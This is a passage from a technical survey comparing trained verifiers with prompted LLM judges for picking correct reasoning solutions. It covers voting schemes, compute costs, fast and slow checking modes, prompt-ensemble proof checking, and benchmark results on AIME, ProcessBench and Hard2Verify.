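A correct solution that scores one point above a wrong one adds 0.31 to the sum, and one that scores a point below adds 1.31. The second term only keeps the scores close to zero. Because the first term depends on differences between scores, it trains the verifier to rank solutions, which is what best-of-N needs. Giving high scores to every solution of a problem that looks easy doesn't lower the loss, whereas Heimdall's training only partly prevented this shortcut.

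Montgomery and colleagues compared the cost of this classifier with that of Heimdall on AIME 2025. A DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters wrote the solutions, and Heimdall is the same size. These are averages for 32 solutions to one problem:

| Task | Operations | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 24 minutes |
| Scoring each with the classifier | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 seconds |
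| One written check of each by Heimdall | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | not stated |
| Two written checks of each by Heimdall | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 57 minutes |

Scoring adds 2% to the operations, while one written check of each solution more than doubles them. Most of this 76-fold difference arises because the classifier has about a twentieth of Heimdall's parameters. The classifier also processes less text, because its input is only the reasoning model's final solution and not the long reasoning before it. Including that reasoning made the classifier less accurate. The difference in time is even larger, because a GPU can process all the tokens of a finished text at once but has to generate new tokens one after another.

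### Combining scores with votes

On its own, the classifier chose worse than a simple vote on three of four benchmarks. The last two rows of this table combine its scores with voting:

| Method, with 32 solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, for comparison | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Voting | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-N with the classifier | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
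| Weighted voting | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic voting | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Weighted voting, which Zhang and colleagues also tried, returns the answer with the highest total score:

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} r_i$$

Pessimistic voting, which Shi and Jin used with Heimdall, takes the average score $\bar{r}_a$ of the $n_a$ solutions that reach answer $a$ and subtracts a penalty for rare answers:

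$$\arg\max_a \left( \bar{r}_a - \alpha\, \frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1} \right)$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, only the average score counts, and as $\alpha$ grows, the method turns into a plain vote. Montgomery and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5.

Suppose that 19 of 32 solutions reach one answer with an average score of 0.3, 12 reach a second answer with an average of 0.6, and one reaches a third answer with a score of 0.95. A plain vote returns the first answer, and best-of-N returns the third. Weighted voting returns the second, with a total of 7.2 against 5.7 for the first and 0.95 for the third. Pessimistic voting also returns the second, with 0.47 against 0.21 and 0.08. When only one solution reaches an answer, a high score for it is often a mistake by the verifier, and such a score has little effect on weighted or pessimistic voting.

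The drawback is that they also ignore a rare correct solution. In the AIME problem at the start, where only one solution reached 601, weighted voting would have returned the popular wrong answer 1, and pessimistic voting with $\alpha = 0.5$ would have returned 6, if the scores listed there are averages. The penalty should therefore be smaller for a more reliable verifier, and Shi and Jin used 0.1 for Heimdall.

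The improvement over voting is small but takes almost no extra compute. The gain on AIME 2025 is 2.5 points, less than one problem out of 30, but scores improved on all four benchmarks. The GPQA result is the most encouraging, because the classifier was trained only on mathematics and still added 2.1 points on science questions.

Scoring takes this little computation only if the verifier is small compared with the solver. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, paired a solver of 1.5 billion parameters with a trained process verifier of 7 billion. Using the verifier's scores to weight a vote over five solutions raised the computation per problem from 9.1 to 52.0 trillion operations. A plain vote over 25 solutions took 44.6 trillion. The weighted vote did better on MATH (78.0% against 76.5%), the source of the verifier's training problems. On the other four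 benchmarks, which covered olympiad mathematics, science, common sense and logic puzzles, the plain vote did better by 0.1 to 4.6 points.

### When written checks are worth their cost

With a large enough budget, Heimdall's written checks overtook the classifier. By then, generating more solutions helps little, and the remaining problem is choosing better among them. Montgomery and colleagues found that Heimdall was most efficient with two checks per solution. The classifier with voting was better for budgets up to $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations per problem, or 22.5 minutes on one GPU. By their figures, that budget is enough for about 34 solutions with classifier scores, or eight or nine solutions with two written checks each. With only one check per solution, Heimdall never caught up, even with 128 solutions.

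The paper's headline figure, a 15.3-point lead for the classifier over Heimdall on AIME 2025, overstates the difference. It applies to a budget of 13.8 minutes, in which, going by the measured times, Heimdall can only generate one solution and check it twice. Checking can't improve the result when there is only one solution to choose from, so the figure compares voting over about 16 solutions with taking a single solution. At 15.7 minutes, enough for Heimdall to generate four solutions and check each twice, the lead was 2.8 points.

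The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the kind of verifier from the effect of its size. Montgomery and colleagues didn't test a generative verifier of 1.5 billion parameters, which would take far less compute than Heimdall. Khalifa and colleagues trained one of that size, and it was surprisingly good at finding errors.

### A verifier with a fast and a slow mode

Most solutions don't need a long check, so a verifier could start with a quick one and think longer only about doubtful cases. In *Solve-Detect-Verify*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FlexiVe, a generative verifier based on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, to work this way. In the fast mode, a template fills in the thinking section of the output, so the model goes straight to a short error report. This uses 27 to 40 times fewer tokens than the slow mode, in which the model thinks first.

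They trained only the fast mode, using reinforcement learning on 1,526 solutions with known errors. The reward was 1 for naming the first wrong step, or for reporting no error in a correct solution, minus a length penalty. The penalty applied to long reports on correct solutions and to reports on flawed solutions whose length fell outside a set range, which left the verifier room to explain an error. The slow mode also became better than the original model's, although it was not trained directly.

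To check a solution, FlexiVe runs the fast mode $k$ times. If a large enough share of the runs agree on the first wrong step, or agree that there is none, FlexiVe returns that verdict. Otherwise, it runs $k/8$ slow checks to decide. Suppose $k = 32$ and a fast check uses a thirtieth of the compute of a slow one. The 32 fast checks then use about as much compute as one slow check. If a quarter of the solutions also need the four slow checks, the average compute per solution is about that of two slow checks.

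The table gives F1 scores on *ProcessBench*. GenPRM is a trained process verifier with 32 billion parameters, here without the ability to run code:

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM, majority of 8 checks | 78.8 | 85.1 | 78.7 | 74.9 | 79.3 |
| FlexiVe, starting with 32 fast checks | 82.8 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 73.4 | 79.7 |
| FlexiVe, starting with 128 fast checks | 83.0 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 75.2 | 80.8 |
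| FlexiVe, 64 slow checks | 88.1 | 90.1 | 86.7 | 80.4 | 86.3 |

Starting with 128 fast checks uses at most about a third as much compute as 64 slow ones and scores 5.5 points lower. The loss is about as large on grade-school problems as on olympiad problems, so hard problems alone don't explain it. One likely reason is that if the fast checks all miss the same error, their verdicts match and the slow mode never runs.

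In the conference version of their paper, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) report that FlexiVe outperforms GenPRM using about 2.3 times fewer operations and a fifteenth of the training data.

Zhong and colleagues also used FlexiVe to shorten the solver's work. Whenever the solver writes a phrase such as "let me double check", the system pauses it and tests whether the solution is already complete. If it is, FlexiVe checks the solution, and the solver gets one more attempt if FlexiVe finds an error. When FlexiVe started with eight fast checks, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 56.6% to 73.3%, or by five problems, with slightly fewer tokens than the solver used alone. Stopping early without a check saved more tokens, but it lowered accuracy on problems from China's mathematical olympiad from 55.5% to 44.4%. Adding FlexiVe brought accuracy on those problems back to 55.5%, with 80% of the tokens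 the solver used alone.

### Scoring unfinished solutions

A separate verifier has to read a solution that the solver has already processed. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the solver score its own solution. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them. The method inserts one special token that draws on these stored results, and a small network turns the output into a score between 0 and 1. A check therefore takes about as much computation as writing one more token.

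Training changes only the special token, the small network and a set of added weights that are active only during a check. The solver's own weights stay the same, so it solves problems exactly as before. The training data are eight solutions per problem, marked by their final answers. The target score after token $t$ of a solution with $T$ tokens is

$$c_t = 0.5 + (y - 0.5)\,\frac{t}{T}$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Halfway through a wrong solution, for example, the target is 0.25. This is a crude label, because the error may come only in the last line, but it costs nothing and lets the verifier score a solution at any point.

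Zhuang and colleagues used the scores in three ways, each with 128 solutions per problem. The first was a weighted vote after discarding the lower-scoring half of the solutions, and the second was plain best-of-N. The third saves tokens by starting all 128 solutions, dropping the lower-scoring half after every 300 tokens and finishing only the last one left:

| Solver and exam | One solution | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Best-of-N | Halving |
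|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 60.3% | 75.4% | 83.3% | 73.4% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 46.7% | 66.5% | 69.3% | 53.9% | 49.0% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 51.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 63.2% | 55.1% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2025 | 36.4% | 41.8% | 49.6% | 47.1% | 47.0% |

The weighted vote did best in every row and also beat votes weighted by several separate verifiers with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Best-of-N was usually worse than a plain vote, as it was with Montgomery and colleagues' classifier.

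Halving reduces the tokens by about 90%. Seven rounds take $300 \times (128 + 64 + \dots + 2) = 76{,}200$ tokens, plus about 2,000 to finish the last solution, while 128 complete solutions of 6,000 tokens each take 768,000. But accuracy was 2.6 to 20.3 points lower than with the weighted vote, and in three of the four rows it was also well below a plain vote over all 128. The same number of tokens would be enough for 13 complete solutions, and a plain vote over those might be as accurate as halving without needing a verifier.

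Like VerifySteer, One-Token Verification needs access to the solver's internal results. It also has to be trained separately for each solver.

### Spending checks where they matter

A verifier can lower accuracy where voting already works. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares a trained selector with voting. On Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, the selector cut the share of wrong choices from 24.7% to 3.1%. But on GSM8K problems where most solutions were right, it chose a right answer 92.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for voting. So it makes sense to use a verifier only where voting is unreliable.

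In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) worked out when a score that takes few resources is enough and when a more demanding check is worthwhile. If the score is a well-calibrated probability that the solution is correct, the best policy has two thresholds. The system accepts solutions above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the more demanding check. The saving depends on how often the score is close to 0 or 1. A score that always equals the solver's average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but can't help the system decide which solutions to check further.

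The algorithm adjusts its thresholds as it runs to keep false acceptances and false rejections near chosen limits. It also sends a small random share of the confident cases to the full check to detect when the quick score goes wrong. On small Sudoku puzzles, it solved 43.1% with 2.87 full checks per puzzle. Running the full check on every step solved 44.2% with 5.32 per puzzle, and the quick score alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest MATH problems, where the score was less decisive, reducing the number of full checks from 2.8 to 2 lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 60%. The full check in these tests was always right, so replacing it with a judge that makes mistakes would lower accuracy further.

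Iyengar's method, SPLIT, instead plans the budget in advance. It uses a small set of problems with known answers to estimate how often the solver and the judges err and how much their errors overlap, then picks how many solutions and checks to use. With prompted judges, its choices came within 0.1 points of the best possible plan on both MATH-500 and GPQA. Always using nine checks per solution lost 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA, because the money would have been better spent on more solutions. Always using one check was fine on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA. In programming contests, stopping at the first program that passed the public tests saved 5 to 25% of the budget at about the same success rate.

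A process verifier can save computation by checking fewer steps of a solution. In a beam search, the solver writes several versions of the next step, the verifier scores them, and the search continues from the best. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, found that scores often barely change from one step to the next, so they tried checking only every $g$ steps. With four versions at each check, going from $g = 1$ to $g = 3$ cuts the computation for checking to a third and for writing to a half, because the solver writes only one version of the steps in between. With $g = 3$, a strong 7-billion-parameter solver reached about 88% on MATH problems, using a quarter of the operations it needed to reach 87.5% with $g = 1$. But a weaker Llama model did best on MATH when the verifier checked every step. Qu (2026),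 in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, concentrated checks on the steps where the system was least certain. This method used 44% fewer checks than beam search and got better results on MATH.

Always following the highest score is risky with an imperfect verifier. In Fadeeva and colleagues' tests, a beam search guided by step scores averaged 46.0% over the five benchmarks, below the 47.9% of a single solution with no verifier. They did better by accepting each step the solver proposed with a probability that rose with two scores, one for whether the step was correct and one for whether the solution was likely to end well. The system built five solutions this way and took a vote. This averaged 63.1%, compared with 59.4% for a weighted vote over 25 solutions, which used slightly less computation. However, it used 6.5 times as many operations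 as a plain vote over 25 solutions, which averaged 56.2%.

### What a prompted judge can also use

The classifier's score and the special token of One-Token Verification are informative only after training. The closest equivalent for a prompted judge is to ask it whether the answer is correct and use the probability it gives to "Yes", without letting it write out a check first. Zhuang and colleagues weighted votes this way with their untrained solvers. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 79.1%, about half the gain from their trained method. For the 32-billion-parameter solver, accuracy stayed at 66.7% on AIME 2024 and rose by less than a point on AIME 2025, where the trained method added almost eight points.

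Zhong and colleagues also tried creating a fast mode by prompting alone, but it was unreliable. Its precision in reporting errors dropped to between 39% and 56%, so many of its reports were false alarms. The untrained model could already check solutions well when it reasoned for longer, and training mainly made its quick judgments usable.

The rules for using a verdict don't require training the judge. Weighted and pessimistic voting, the two thresholds, SPLIT and the switch from fast to slow checks work with scores or verdicts from any source, although setting some up requires problems with known answers. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) applies such a rule to two prompted Qwen models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The rule learns to use the smaller model mostly on easy problems and the larger one more often on hard problems.

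Training can still reduce the computing such a rule needs. Nie and colleagues built a method where a model proposes possible errors in a solution and then tests each one. It works with untrained models, but after training it could reject the same 58% of wrong solutions with just over a quarter of the computing.

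## When a prompted model matches or beats a trained verifier

Training a verifier is worthwhile only if it outperforms prompted models for long enough. A developer who relies on prompts can switch to a better model as soon as one appears, write better prompts, or extract more information from the judge's answer. Any of these can shrink or reverse the trained verifier's lead.

### How trained verifiers age

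*Hard2Verify* compared prompted models with trained process verifiers on solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent competition problems. The largest trained one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, has 72 billion parameters and scores each step without writing a check. These are harmonic-mean F1 scores, on which a coin toss would get 50:

| Verifier | Judging each step | Judging the whole solution | Finding the first error |
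|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 26.4 | 46.9 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, trained | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 53.5 | 72.5 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 51.8 | 63.2 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, prompted | 61.9 | 71.0 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |

The trained verifier clearly beats the prompted model of the same size and generation, so training helped at the time. But Qwen3-8B, a general model from the next generation with a ninth of the parameters, beats the trained verifier at judging both steps and whole solutions. Zhou and colleagues, who developed VerifySteer, cite this result as a reason to avoid training verifiers. They point out that the Qwen process verifiers needed 860,000 training examples and that newer general models can overtake such a verifier within months.

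Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B were, however, worse than the trained verifier at finding the first error, and Qwen3-32B was also slightly worse at judging whole solutions. UniversalPRM, a trained verifier with only 7 billion parameters, beat Qwen3-8B at judging steps with a score of 60.3, but did poorly on the other two tasks. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of using newer models from the effect of using more computation, since the Qwen3 models could write up to 32,000 tokens per check and the trained verifiers wrote none.

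Most of the low scores occur because weaker judges accept almost every step. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on *ProcessBench* but only 2.5 at finding the first error here. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, approved a step that stated a general claim but proved it for only a single value.

A trained verifier can also become less reliable when the solvers change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) trained judges on responses from older models (such as Gemma 2 and Qwen2) and tested them on responses from their successors (Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5). The judges had difficulty with the newer responses, and the paper concludes that judges need training on up-to-date responses. Judges trained on newer responses still worked on older ones to some degree, so a developer who retrains doesn't have to keep the old verifier for the old solver. All of the trained judges had difficulty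 with questions outside their training data.

### Why stronger solvers are harder to check

Training doesn't explain all of this decline, because prompted judges also do worse on stronger solvers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 prompted models check each other's solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions on knowledge and logic. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every solver had made a mistake, so the drop isn't due to the solvers failing on different problems.

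Suppose a solver is right half the time and the judge accepts 90% of its correct solutions. If the judge rejects 68% of the wrong ones, 74% of what it accepts is correct. If it rejects 17% of them, only 52% is correct, barely above the 50% without checking.

The likely reason is that weak and strong solvers make different kinds of mistakes. Weak solvers contradict themselves or make other errors that are easy to spot. Strong solvers make fewer such errors, which Zhou and colleagues confirmed by having another model count them. When a strong solver misses a case early, the rest of the solution follows consistently from the omission, so the judge receives a well-organized argument.

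They also found out why checking ability follows solving ability. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. A judge that can't solve a problem will therefore reject correct answers to it. How closely the two abilities are related depends on the difficulty:

- On problems of medium difficulty, judges' balanced accuracy rose almost in a straight line with their solving ability.
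- On hard mathematics problems, it leveled off at around 65%, even for the best solvers.
- On easy problems, it rose steeply once a judge could solve about 90% of them itself.

This favors prompting, because each improvement in general models also improves their checking, while a trained verifier still has only the solving ability of the model it came from. But when the solver was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o added little more as a judge than the small Qwen2.5-7B did, and neither added much. The judge helped weaker solvers most. On 181 fairly easy problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points without checking and by 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered the solutions of both.

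Lu and colleagues found that, across 21 instruction-tuned models, better solvers were more accurate judges overall. But the better a model was at solving, the more often it accepted wrong solutions from itself or other models in its family, although it accepted wrong solutions from other families slightly less often. The benefit of checking also shrank as the judge's own solutions became more similar to the solver's. Replacing a judge with the newest model from the solver's family may therefore help less than expected. Trying a different family with a prompted judge only requires changing the model name, while a trained verifier would require retraining.

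### Drawing out ability with prompts

Before rewriting a prompt, a developer can let the judge reason longer. In *Hard2Verify*, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the F1 for judging steps from 59.7 to 70.9 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 61.5 to 74.6 for GPT-OSS-120B. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort checks from the smaller model barely helped. According to the paper, this is because steps must be checked in order, so 16 low-effort checks can't replace one high-effort check.

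Xu and colleagues trained the evaluator FARE from GPT-OSS-20B at low effort, raising its F1 for finding the first error on this benchmark from 31.4 to 41.5. The untrained model at high effort scored 45.3, or 57.8 when it labelled every step and a program picked out the first one labelled wrong. Most or all of the gain from training on this test was therefore also available by giving an untrained model more time. However, the two studies used different prompts, and high effort uses more tokens, so FARE may still be the better choice on a small budget.

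Naik and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to replace training with prompts. They tested two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four open ones on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This 11-point gap is small given how much better frontier models are at solving such problems. The open models fell behind mostly because they accepted flawed proofs more often, by 13.3 points on average. They rejected correct proofs about as often as the frontier models or less often, with an average difference of 1.1 points.

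In some cases, the choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of model. One of the three prompts, taken from Mahdavi and colleagues, demands a strict step-by-step review. With GPT-5.2, it led to so many false rejections that balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points, although their strictest prompt had matched reinforcement learning on an older Qwen model.

Naik and colleagues then read the checks in which models had accepted flawed proofs, and found two common failures. In the first, the judge copies the flawed step into its own check. For example, GPT-OSS-120B repeated a proof's invalid combination of inequalities without examining it. In the second, the judge repairs the proof without saying so. When a proof left out part of a case analysis, the model invented the missing justification and accepted the proof as if it had included it. A judge that makes the second mistake may understand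 the mathematics well, but it checks whether the claim is true instead of whether the proof establishes it.

To find prompts that prevent these failures, they had Claude Code, a coding agent, repeatedly rewrite prompts and test them on 140 flawed proofs. GPT-5 Mini had located the errors in these proofs using reference solutions. The search produced 12 prompts. GPT-OSS-120B found the right error in 137 of the proofs with at least one of these prompts, and in 108 with the best single prompt. One of the 12 makes use of the model's tendency to repair proofs by telling it to repair the proof and reject it if any repair was necessary.

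These prompts were too strict to use alone, with false rejection rates of up to 37.3%. The ability they drew out also varied by model, since Qwen3.5-35B reported errors in only 90 of the 140 proofs. A second search therefore looked for a set of prompts that also accepts correct proofs. The result uses eight prompts in 12 calls:

- a general grading prompt, which runs five times
- seven specialized prompts, which run once each and cover matters such as whether the proof shows exactly what the problem asks, or whether it meets the conditions of each theorem it uses

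A proof passes if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favorable. On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% with its best single prompt to 85.2%, higher than either frontier model scored with a single prompt. The share of proofs on which three repeated runs all agreed rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

The variety of the prompts is essential because one prompt can catch an error that another misses every time. Merging them all into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt. Running the best single prompt 12 times also did worse than the mixed set, even at its best threshold.

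### What twelve calls cost

Twelve calls to a prompted model take 12 times as much computing as one call to a trained verifier of the same size, if the checks are equally long. If each check is as long as the proof, and the proof takes one unit of computing, the total for the proof and its checks is 13 units with the prompted model and 2 with the trained verifier. If the trained verifier's check is twice as long, its total is 3 units.

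The actual difference is smaller if the system makes the calls one at a time and stops once the result is settled. A plainly flawed proof then needs only five calls, because five unfavorable verdicts rule out eight favorable ones, and a plainly correct proof needs eight. But the prompts place their instructions before the proof, so the software can't reuse its reading of the proof from one prompt to another and has to read it eight times, once for each prompt.

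Finding the prompts also takes computing and labels. Naik and colleagues searched on 200 graded proofs and used 400 more to choose among the best candidates. If each of the 30 rounds of the second search tested a set of prompts with 12 calls on each of the 200 proofs, that search alone took 72,000 checks. Singhi and colleagues used about 120,000 GPT-4o checks to build their training set, so a search of this kind is closer in scale to preparing a small training run than to writing a prompt by hand.

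But prompts carry over to other models much more easily than trained weights. Naik and colleagues tuned their prompts only on GPT-OSS-120B, and the prompts improved all four open models on all three sets of proofs. When a better model replaces the judge, the developer can keep the prompts and only has to check that they still work.

### Reading the verdict more finely

A third approach changes only how the software reads the judge's answer. Suppose a judge scores solutions from 1 to 5. For solution A, it assigns a probability of 60% to a score of 5 and 40% to a 4. For solution B, it assigns 60% to a 5 and 40% to a 2. The usual method takes the most probable score, so both solutions get a 5 and tie. Averaging over the whole distribution gives 4.6 for A and 3.8 for B, which ranks A higher.

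Kwok and colleagues built LLM-as-a-Verifier on this idea. If there are $G$ possible scores, a single check gives a solution the value

$$\bar{s} = \phi_1 P_1 + \phi_2 P_2 + \dots + \phi_G P_G$$

where $\phi_g$ is the number that the $g$-th score token stands for and $P_g$ is the probability that the judge gives to this token. The solution's final value is the average of $\bar{s}$ over several repeated checks under each of several criteria. The method extends what Zhang and colleagues did with the probability of "Yes", but with 20 levels instead of two and without training. The judge sees two solutions at a time and analyzes both before scoring them. For programming agents, the three criteria are whether the attempt meets the specification, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.

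In one task, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its result. One attempt compared the old and new results on the real database, and a failed attempt never did. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the two 100 times:

| How the software reads the score | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Failed attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
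| Average score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking the 88 ties at random would have favored the correct attempt about 56% of the time, so the averages do contain information. They also introduce errors by breaking some ties the wrong way.

When comparing pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench V2 tasks, the ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score 26.7% of the time. A single check with averaged scores, which requires no training, was about as accurate as 16 ordinary checks. Repeating the check more times and adding more criteria each raised accuracy by a few points at most. The highest accuracy at picking the successful attempt from a pair was 78.3%.

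Kwok and colleagues then used the method to choose among complete attempts. On Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task, and selection raised its score from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect selection would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults, they chose among three attempts, each by a different model, and scored 78.2%, compared with 76.8% for the best single model and 84.4% for perfect selection. On MedAgentBench, which tests work with medical records, selection raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 70.2% to 73.3%.

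The gains are small in absolute terms. On SWE-bench Verified, the lead over the best single model is seven faults fixed. But the judge on the two programming benchmarks helped even though it was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model than GPT-5.5. Failures may be easier to spot in an agent's record of commands and error messages than in a polished proof.

The direct comparison with trained models comes from robotics, where the task is to tell which of two videos shows a robot making more progress. Qwen 3.6, a general model with 35 billion parameters, was right 87.4% of the time with averaged scores. Two models trained on robot data, with 8 and 4 billion parameters, reached 81.4% and 78.8%. Qwen's larger size probably helped, but with ordinary scores, which are coarser, it reached only 70.8%, below both trained models.

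Trained verifiers can use the same technique. When Kwok and colleagues used averaged scores and eight repetitions with the 8-billion-parameter robotics model, the average gap between its ratings and human ratings fell from 1.11 to 0.72. A fair test would use the finer scores for both kinds of verifier.

The full method also takes many calls. Comparing one pair takes 24 calls, with eight repetitions for each of three criteria, so comparing all ten pairs among five attempts would take 240. For larger pools, Kwok and colleagues first compare each attempt with two neighbors, then compare every attempt with only the few that did best. The method works best with models whose token probabilities are available. Some frontier models don't provide them, so the method needs a two-stage workaround for those.

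### What training adds to a good prompted system

The strongest reply in favor of training is that it can improve a system that already uses prompts well. Nie and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-120B. In OSVerify, their method of proposing errors and then testing them, the first stage searches each part of a solution as well as the whole. A second prompt then judges 16 times whether each proposed error is real and serious. They trained only this second stage, by reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of wrong solutions rejected when a method may reject at most 5% of the correct ones:

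| Problems | Voting over 16 checks | OSVerify, prompted | OSVerify, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| *Hard2Verify* | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Research mathematics | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Reorganizing the check without training brought a larger gain than training did on all three sets. Training then added 19 points on Putnam problems, but the training data included other problems from the same competition. It added four points on research problems, which were new to the verifier. It added nothing on *Hard2Verify*, because the prompted second stage already confirmed nearly every real error the first stage had proposed. On the research problems, changing the model had about the same effect as training, and the prompted system reached 60.0% with GPT-5 Mini.

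Training mattered most under the strictest condition, which was that a method reject no correct Putnam solutions. The prompted system then can't reject any solutions at all, because it gives at least one correct solution as bad a score as the worst wrong one. The trained system still rejected 85.8% of the wrong solutions. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds for all methods on the test solutions themselves, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

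*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) looks at a harder task, giving partial credit. Its program, TROJAN, has Claude Opus 4.6 insert errors into a correct solution that should lower the grade by a chosen number of points out of seven. The model then criticizes and revises the proof until it matches the intended grade, so the grade is known without a human grader. When experts reviewed 50 of these proofs, 83% of the intended grades were within one point of theirs.

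They fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on such proofs from four competitions and tested them on proofs made in the same way. The measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalizes large differences in grade more than small ones. They also report the bias, which is the average difference between the model's grade and the right one, and the root mean square error. Since the squared error is the sum of the squared bias and the squared spread of the errors around it, one can work out the spread:

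| Model | Help given to the grader | Agreement | Bias | Spread of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | solution and marking scheme | 0.02 → 0.35 | 3.23 → 0.27 | 2.4 → 2.1 |
| 27 billion | solution and marking scheme | 0.36 → 0.47 | 1.54 → 0.77 | 2.6 → 2.0 |
| 9 billion | none | 0.06 → 0.07 | 0.63 → 0.39 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| 27 billion | none | −0.11 → 0.06 | −3.40 → 0.21 | 2.3 → 2.5 |

When the graders could see a reference solution and a marking scheme, training made them less biased and more precise. Without this help, they were still close to chance after training. The larger model no longer graded 3.4 points too low, but its errors became slightly more spread out, so it had learned which grades are typical and not how to find mistakes. Mahdavi and colleagues described this kind of recalibration.

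The gains also apply to models that graded without thinking first, which is not how anyone would use them on hard proofs. Ospanov and colleagues obtained a comparable improvement without training. In their method, MABGrader, the model writes a defense of each of the eight possible grades and then repeatedly rates how fair a defended grade is. At round $t$, it rates the grade $g$ with the highest value of

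$$\hat{\mu}_g + c\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N_g}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}_g$ is the average rating of that grade so far, $N_g$ is how often the model has rated it, and $c$ controls how much the method explores. Promising grades and rarely examined ones therefore get most of the attention. With thinking turned on, the 27-billion-parameter model's agreement with experts rose from 0.41 with the best ordinary prompt and 16 votes to 0.57. That test used 48 solutions with errors planted by people, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the table, and the method works only when a reference solution is available.

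Planted errors would make it much easier to retrain a verifier whenever solvers change, because no one would have to grade the new data. But they may differ from the mistakes solvers actually make, which is why *Hard2Verify* used only natural errors. The table doesn't include a test on natural errors, which would show whether training on planted errors carries over to them.

The best evidence that training helps a capable model is still that Kong and colleagues' verifier outperforms a prompted GPT-5.5, although its lead may be smaller on problems from outside their benchmark.

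### How well frontier models check proofs now

Frontier models are useful but not yet dependable proof checkers. On the 48 solutions with errors planted by people, two experts agreed at 0.76. None of the 14 models that Ospanov and colleagues tested with ordinary prompts reached 0.70, even with the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53. Yes-or-no verdicts are easier. GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted 5% of the flawed proofs in IMO-GradingBench, compared with 14% for GPT-OSS-120B with the twelve-call method.

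Prompted frontier models can also find errors in research. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with such models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI and found a mistake in every one, which experts confirmed, although the main results held after corrections. OSVerify also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 50 years. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and a GPT-6 model had missed it. These results show that a better procedure can help models find more errors even when nobody has trained them to check reasoning, though they don't show how many false alarms the procedure raised.

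### When to train and when to prompt

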